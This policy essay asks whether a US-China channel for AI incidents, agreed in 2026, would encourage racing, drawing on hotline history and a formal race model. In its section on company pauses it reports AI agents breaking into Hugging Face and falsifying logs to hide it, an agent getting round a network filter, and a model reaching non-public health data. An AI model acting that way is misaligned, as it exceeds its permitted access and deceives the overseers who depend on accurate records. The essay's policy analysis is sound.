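Relapse seems to depend on how hard the mediator pushes. Summarizing Beardsley's later book, *The study of conflict mediation by political scientists* (Social Science Space, 2012) reports that the trade-off between short-term and long-term peace is starkest under heavy-handed mediators. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compares three styles: helping the parties communicate, proposing terms, and using rewards and threats. Rewards and threats did most to produce a formal agreement and end the crisis. A hotline is closest to helping the parties communicate, and it involves no outside pressure that could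 later fade.

Two states could still use a hotline to arrange a pause that one of them exploits. After American threats produced a ceasefire in Kosovo in October 1998, the rebels reoccupied territory and resumed their attacks. According to Kuperman, their military leader, Agim Çeku, later called the ceasefire "very useful for us". Two navies that stopped a confrontation by telephone could likewise use the lull to bring up more ships, whether or not the hotline had made them bolder beforehand.

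### How a hotline compares with a rescuer

The danger of emboldening someone should depend on who bears the loss, how certain the help is, and whether the helper can punish recklessness.

| Arrangement | Who bears the loss | Certainty of help | Power to punish recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| American brokering in South Asia | Mostly India and Pakistan | Likely, but not promised | Washington can side with the other rival |
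| Humanitarian intervention | Mostly civilians, with some cost to the interveners | Uncertain | Weak once civilians are dying |
| Unconditional alliance | The ally and its protector | Promised, even if the ally strikes first | The protector must break its promise |
| Conditional alliance | The ally and its protector | Promised if the ally is attacked | The protector can refuse under the treaty |
| Bilateral hotline | The two rivals | Depends on the rival answering | The rival can refuse to answer or retaliate, at some risk to itself |

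On the first measure, a hotline gives the least reason to take risks. Washington could lose soldiers defending an ally, but nobody answering a hotline has agreed to fight the caller's war. The help is also uncertain, since Beijing has left calls unanswered. Uncertain help can still encourage risk-taking, as when Bosnia's leaders gambled on an intervention that nobody had promised. But they were hoping for foreign armies, which is much more than the conversation a hotline offers.

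The power to punish is harder to judge. The person who answers a hotline represents the government that the caller has provoked, and so has more reason to punish recklessness than a sympathetic protector would. But refusing to talk endangers both sides, so a threat to refuse may be hard to believe. NATO had the same difficulty in Kosovo, where it declared that it would not become the rebels' air force, but the rebels correctly guessed that it would intervene. Kuperman argues that outsiders can make such refusals believable only by repeatedly declining to rescue groups that provoke violence. Beijing's habit of ignoring American calls could make its refusals believable in the same way, but it also leaves a captain who has had an accident with nobody to talk to.

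The alliance estimates also suggest how much a hotline might embolden a government. If a hotline halved the danger of each confrontation, confrontations would have to more than double before total risk rose. In the study by Benson and colleagues, even a promise to fight alongside a state that was demanding change slightly less than doubled its odds of starting a dispute, though with a wide margin of error. A hotline offers far less than that promise and would probably embolden a government less. The comparison is weaker for a hotline that barely reduces the danger, because a small rise in confrontations could cancel the benefit. It is weaker still if one government uses the line to assure the other that it will not intervene, because that assurance is much closer to an ally's promise.

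## Whether AI incident channels excuse racing

Private companies build most of the world's advanced AI, whereas navies patrol on government orders. An AI incident hotline between Washington and Beijing therefore connects two governments that mostly don't take the risks themselves. The worry is that the hotline could still encourage racing by making accidents less frightening or by giving politicians an excuse for refusing to slow down.

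### The agreement of September 2026

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's state visit, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI means "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. A day later, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, used almost the same wording, with "AI" in place of "SI". Both texts describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Neither defines an incident, names anyone to run the channel or mentions a limit on AI development. Some coverage made the channel sound more developed than it was. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China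 Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts, called it "nuclear-hotline-style" in its headline.

The two governments had been working towards this for months. In May, after Trump's visit to China, Beijing confirmed plans for a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Officials also discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the September summit, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported.

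The US and China scheduled the next exchange for November. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the coming meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public document explained who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. The governments had not announced a separate date for the talks.

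Trump and Xi met on 19 November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but that no written statement from the talks included this. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In the Chinese account, relayed by The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety.

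Reports of the Shenzhen meeting mention neither a separate session of the AI dialogue nor a working incident channel. The presidents' conversation may have served as the November exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University, said working teams should now make sure the leaders' earlier understandings were put into practice. He was speaking about the whole relationship, but his remark also fits the AI channel.

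### An objection that is mostly implicit

The objection that AI incident channels excuse racing has no prominent advocate. In VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, five American specialists discussed the channel's possible triggers, its staffing and the modest results they expected from the talks, but none argued that it would excuse racing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure. The argument therefore has to be reconstructed from the military version of the objection and from politicians' statements about the AI race.

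Suppose a government holds its AI companies back partly because it fears that an accident could cause a crisis with its rival. A reliable channel makes such a crisis less likely, so the government lets the companies go faster. This would be risk compensation, and it would happen only if all four premises of the moral hazard objection held.

The channel might also provide political cover or substitute for a pause or a treaty, even if it makes no one less afraid of accidents. A president who has no intention of limiting AI development could cite it as proof that he has dealt with the danger.

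This difference matters because the two governments have published so little. A channel will lead officials to take more risks only if they think it would work, and in November 2026 they had few public grounds for thinking so. Political cover and substitution require only an announcement, so they are the more immediate concerns, even though risk compensation is the more interesting theory.

### Whose fear a channel would reduce

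If a company's AI system breaks into a hospital's computers, the company may face lawsuits, lose customers and have to withdraw the system. A call from Washington to Beijing doesn't change any of these consequences. Some of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients, so AI companies do have an ordinary moral hazard problem, but they have it with or without a channel between governments.

A channel is better suited to easing a government's fear that its rival will misread an accident. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack. If an American AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a Chinese power company during a test, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered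 the break-in. The warning would relieve a fear of attack, like the American calls of autumn 2020 about a rumoured attack. It could make Washington bolder only if that fear had been leading it to restrain American companies.

Trump's public statements suggest that he worries more about American leadership and economic losses than about a misunderstanding with Beijing. The Straits Times reported that he said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) reports that after the Shenzhen summit he told Fox News he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". An official who worries mainly about losing the race or the money has little fear of a misunderstanding that the channel could remove.

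The objection fits military AI better, because governments take the risks themselves. If they could use a channel to explain a drone malfunction, both armed forces might be readier to use drones they had not fully tested. Frudd reports that on 30 September, days after the two countries agreed on the channel, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the US military's AI and drone capabilities. But a plan of that size probably took much longer than five days to prepare. China's military also has its own reason to hurry. It wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries do, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA.

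### The company pauses of 2026

In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, then tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report relayed by VOA. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, a rival developer, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after incidents with its own models. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models after one of its agents got round a network filter, according to the Press Trust of India.

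These pauses are good evidence that incidents restrain AI companies, but weaker evidence for premise 1, which concerns fear of an accident before it happens. Whatever fear the companies had before the summer did not stop them from running the tests that went wrong. There is also no sign that they paused because they were worried about Beijing's reaction. The behaviour of their own models and the damage to their reputations gave them enough reason to pause.

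A channel could nevertheless weaken this restraint by keeping incidents secret, since companies lose public trust only when the public finds out. If a confidential line between governments became the normal place to report an accident, a company might tell officials and no one else. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how it protected sensitive information. But too much protection could spare companies the publicity that encourages them to be careful.

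The channel could also make incidents harder to conceal. Triolo said each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. A company that might once have kept an accident secret would then have to tell a regulator, and perhaps explain why it happened. Whether companies became more or less careful would depend on how much of that information reached the public.

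In his remarks on military AI, Liao predicts that fatal mistakes "will happen repeatedly until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". If he is right, a channel that quietly contained small incidents could delay the moment when governments reconsider. It could also spare them the catastrophe if they learned the same lesson from the small incidents.

The timing does not support the objection. OpenAI's wider pause became public on the day that Washington and Beijing agreed on the channel. Three days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company was shelving a model it had planned to release in October. So a leading developer was becoming more cautious just as the channel was supposed to make caution less necessary. But the channel was not yet working, so this is weak evidence of what companies would do once it was.

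### When a safer race becomes more dangerous

Formal models of AI races can show how extra safety might make a disaster more likely. In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability s. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

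Suppose there are two teams, both know how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader takes precautions s, the laggard can win by taking slightly less than s − d. Its expected payoff is then about s − d, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile when s is greater than d/e. The most precautions the leader can take without tempting the laggard to overtake are therefore

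s = d/e

or 1 if d/e is higher than that. A small lead or strong enmity leaves the leader less room to be careful.

This model has no incident channel, but it is easy to add one. Suppose the channel averts a share q of the disasters that would otherwise happen, whichever team wins. Cutting precautions is now less dangerous for the laggard, so it is more willing to cut them in order to win. The leader has to cut its own precautions in response, to

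s = d/e − q/(1 − q)

The leader never needs to reduce its precautions below d, because at that level the laggard couldn't overtake it even by taking none. The chance of disaster is (1 − q)(1 − s).

In the table, the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5. These values are for illustration only.

| Share of disasters the channel averts | Leader's precautions | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster if precautions stayed at 0.8 |
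|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.69 | 28% | 18% |
| 25% | 0.47 | 40% | 15% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 30% | 10% |
| 75% | 0.40 | 15% | 5% |

In this race, a channel that averts a quarter of disasters doubles the chance that one happens. The channel makes the race safer only if it averts more than two-thirds of them. As the channel becomes more effective, the danger rises and then falls, as it did in the model of provocative operations. This result depends heavily on how close and hostile the race is. If the lead were twice as large, or enmity half as strong, the leader would take full precautions with or without a channel that averted a quarter of disasters.

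The real race has some features of the dangerous case. According to VOA, McGuire said at a panel discussion that the United States has an advantage in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins", which Frudd reports, suggests that he sees a Chinese victory as very bad even without an accident, which corresponds to a high value of e in the model.

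Other features of the model are much less realistic. Its teams have no reason to be careful except fear of disaster, whereas real companies also worry about lawsuits and customers. The teams also know the exact size of the lead and react to any change in risk, however small. A US–China channel might stop some accidents becoming international crises, but it could do little about an AI system that escaped its developer's control, so its q would probably be low. In the model, even a channel that averts 1 per cent of disasters raises the risk from 20 to 20.8 per cent. Real companies are unlikely to rewrite their safety plans because a channel would avert 1 per cent of disasters.

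In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe apply similar reasoning to states that compete for a risky technology and can gain ground by sacrificing safety. A state that expects to lose has a reason to gamble, because it has less to lose from an accident than a state that expects to win. The racing objection is usually easiest to imagine with Trump in charge, but if China is behind, its developers might be the first to exploit a safer race.

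Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can grow as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, which raises a separate worry about the AI dialogue. Officials who compared how well their countries' models performed might discover that the race was closer than either side had thought, and both might then cut precautions.

### Political cover and substitution

Trump opposed limits on AI before the United States and China agreed on the channel. Before the summit, he said that AI would be a big topic but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and he claimed that China took the same position, according to the AFP report in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The day after the agreement, he said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", CBS News reported. He had already taken that position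 without the channel, so the channel could at most have made it easier to defend, even though the timing might suggest that it gave him an excuse.

To show that the incident channel excused racing, a critic would need examples of officials citing it when asked to slow AI development. Bessent came fairly close in November, when CNBC asked him how Washington could work with Beijing to limit military AI and still win the race. He replied that these were "two very different" matters, that the United States "must stay ahead", and that the agreement on human involvement had nothing to do with competition, according to Frudd. Bessent was using an agreement with China to show that racing and safety were compatible. However, he was talking about military decisions rather than the incident channel. He justified staying ahead by citing the danger of Chinese models and did not claim that an agreement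 had made racing safe.

Trump has also sounded slightly more open to regulation since September. After Shenzhen he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China and said both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but at the summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. Neither statement commits him to much. Still, if the channel had given him all the excuse he needed to race, he would have had little reason to endorse even moderate regulation.

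The channel is unlikely to have displaced a treaty or a joint pause. Trump had ruled out new limits before the summit, and McGuire thought the summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

The agreement could still have weakened domestic pressure for regulation. According to ChinaTechNews.com, it followed weeks of calls for stricter AI rules from prominent people in technology and politics. Some of that pressure continued. In late November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called on her colleagues to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and said this could not wait until 2027. If members of Congress who had supported a pause began to argue that the channel made one unnecessary, that would be much better evidence than the timing that the channel was substituting for regulation.

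### How AI accidents differ from naval patrols

A navy can use the danger of a collision to put pressure on a rival. It's hard to see how a government could do the same with an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control, since the government can't decide where the agent goes or when it stops. An incident channel therefore takes away little or no bargaining power, and neither side has Schelling's reason for keeping the danger high. This answers the complaint about lost leverage, but it doesn't fully answer the racing objection, because a company can choose to race without intending an accident.

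Safer military encounters mainly benefit Washington, but both countries are exposed to AI accidents. An AI agent can reach computers in either country, and its developer may not know where it has gone. The harm can spread as far as Australia, where OpenAI said one of its models had entered non-public parts of a health statistics service, according to EconoTimes. The company said it found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Both governments would benefit from a warning, even if American companies caused more of the incidents.

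Countries that share the risk of a serious accident still have a reason to race too fast, because the winner would get most of the benefit while an accident could harm people everywhere. That reason exists with or without the channel. In the model above, the channel makes things worse only by reducing the downside of cutting precautions.

One reply to the worry about substitution is that the hotline did not stop Washington and Moscow from agreeing to limit weapons tests. They signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963 and, less than seven weeks later, on 5 August, joined Britain in signing a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The hotline probably did little to bring the treaty about, since talks on a test ban had begun in 1958 and the missile crisis had frightened both sides. The superpowers went on testing underground, so a sceptic could add that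 the partial ban may itself have been a substitute for a complete one, though that would be a criticism of the treaty rather than the hotline.

Washington and Moscow were already negotiating a test ban when they agreed on the hotline in 1963, while Trump has rejected the idea of putting brakes on AI. An incident channel doesn't prevent a later agreement, but the 1963 example gives no reason to expect one when a government doesn't want it.

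### Why Beijing agreed to the channel

If a hotline for AI incidents encourages racing the way seat belts are said to encourage reckless driving, Beijing should have refused one. American companies would race harder, and China would suffer both from the accidents and from falling behind.

Beijing may not apply that argument to AI. An AI channel does not protect American patrols near China or suggest that they are legitimate, but it might protect Chinese hospitals and power companies. Xi has said repeatedly that AI must remain under human control, including at the White House in September and in Shenzhen. A channel fits that message and presents China as Washington's equal in managing the technology.

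Beijing also gave up very little by accepting the channel, which has no public deadline for replying, no duty to share evidence and no limit on Chinese companies. A government worried about moral hazard could still accept such an arrangement, because it can refuse to make the channel reliable.

China also had reasons to please Trump. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, as saying that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". Cooperation on AI safety was one of the few things the two presidents could announce in Shenzhen while their officials argued over chips.

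This is consistent with Freeman and McFarland's suggestion that Beijing values negotiating crisis mechanisms more than using them. So is a Chinese academic view of the May summit from Fudan University (2026), which credited the meeting with helping to move AI issues into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". Beijing's acceptance is therefore only weak evidence about its views on moral hazard. As with the military memorandum, its response to precise terms would be better evidence.

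### Terms that would limit the hazard

A government can't warn its rival about an accident it hasn't heard of, so Triolo's domestic reporting duty would have to come first. The duty would also address part of the objection, because a company that had to report every serious incident promptly, with a penalty for concealment, would face worse consequences from accidents than it does now. In the Hugging Face case the agents falsified logs, so companies would also need records that their own systems could not alter.

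The two governments would then have to decide which incidents warrant an alert. Triolo suggests one whenever an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Australian service had been Chinese, the OpenAI incident would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

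A low threshold would create more work and more chances for embarrassment, but it would also produce a record of near misses, which could show whether accidents became more common after the channel opened. With a high threshold, the governments might have to wait for several disasters before they could tell. One solution would be for technical staff to handle minor alerts and leaders only the gravest. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly.

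Sharing the findings afterwards would help keep the channel from being used to hide accidents. The government whose company was responsible could publish the cause and the remedy once the immediate danger had passed, but it should leave out how capable the model was, since that could make the race closer. Chan, in EconoTimes, likewise suggested starting with limited technical information that did not expose sensitive details. Causes of failure and testing methods seem the best information to share, because a rival can use them to avoid an accident without learning much about who is ahead.

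The governments could also link the channel to a limit on development, much as a cap on patrols would keep safer encounters from becoming more frequent. For example, they might agree that any developer responsible for a serious incident must stop the training involved until it has found the cause. The companies' pauses in the summer of 2026 suggest that this is practical. But if every alert led to a pause, companies and governments would have a reason not to send alerts. The pause would therefore have to apply whenever a serious incident occurred, whoever reported it, and last longer if the developer had tried to hide the incident.

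Testing before release would avoid that problem because it doesn't depend on anyone admitting to an accident. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange testing practices, but requiring tests would do more to slow a reckless developer. If either government insisted on that requirement before opening the channel, however, they might end up with neither the requirement nor the channel. They could open the channel first and set a date to review the number of alerts, the companies' responses and the case for stricter limits.
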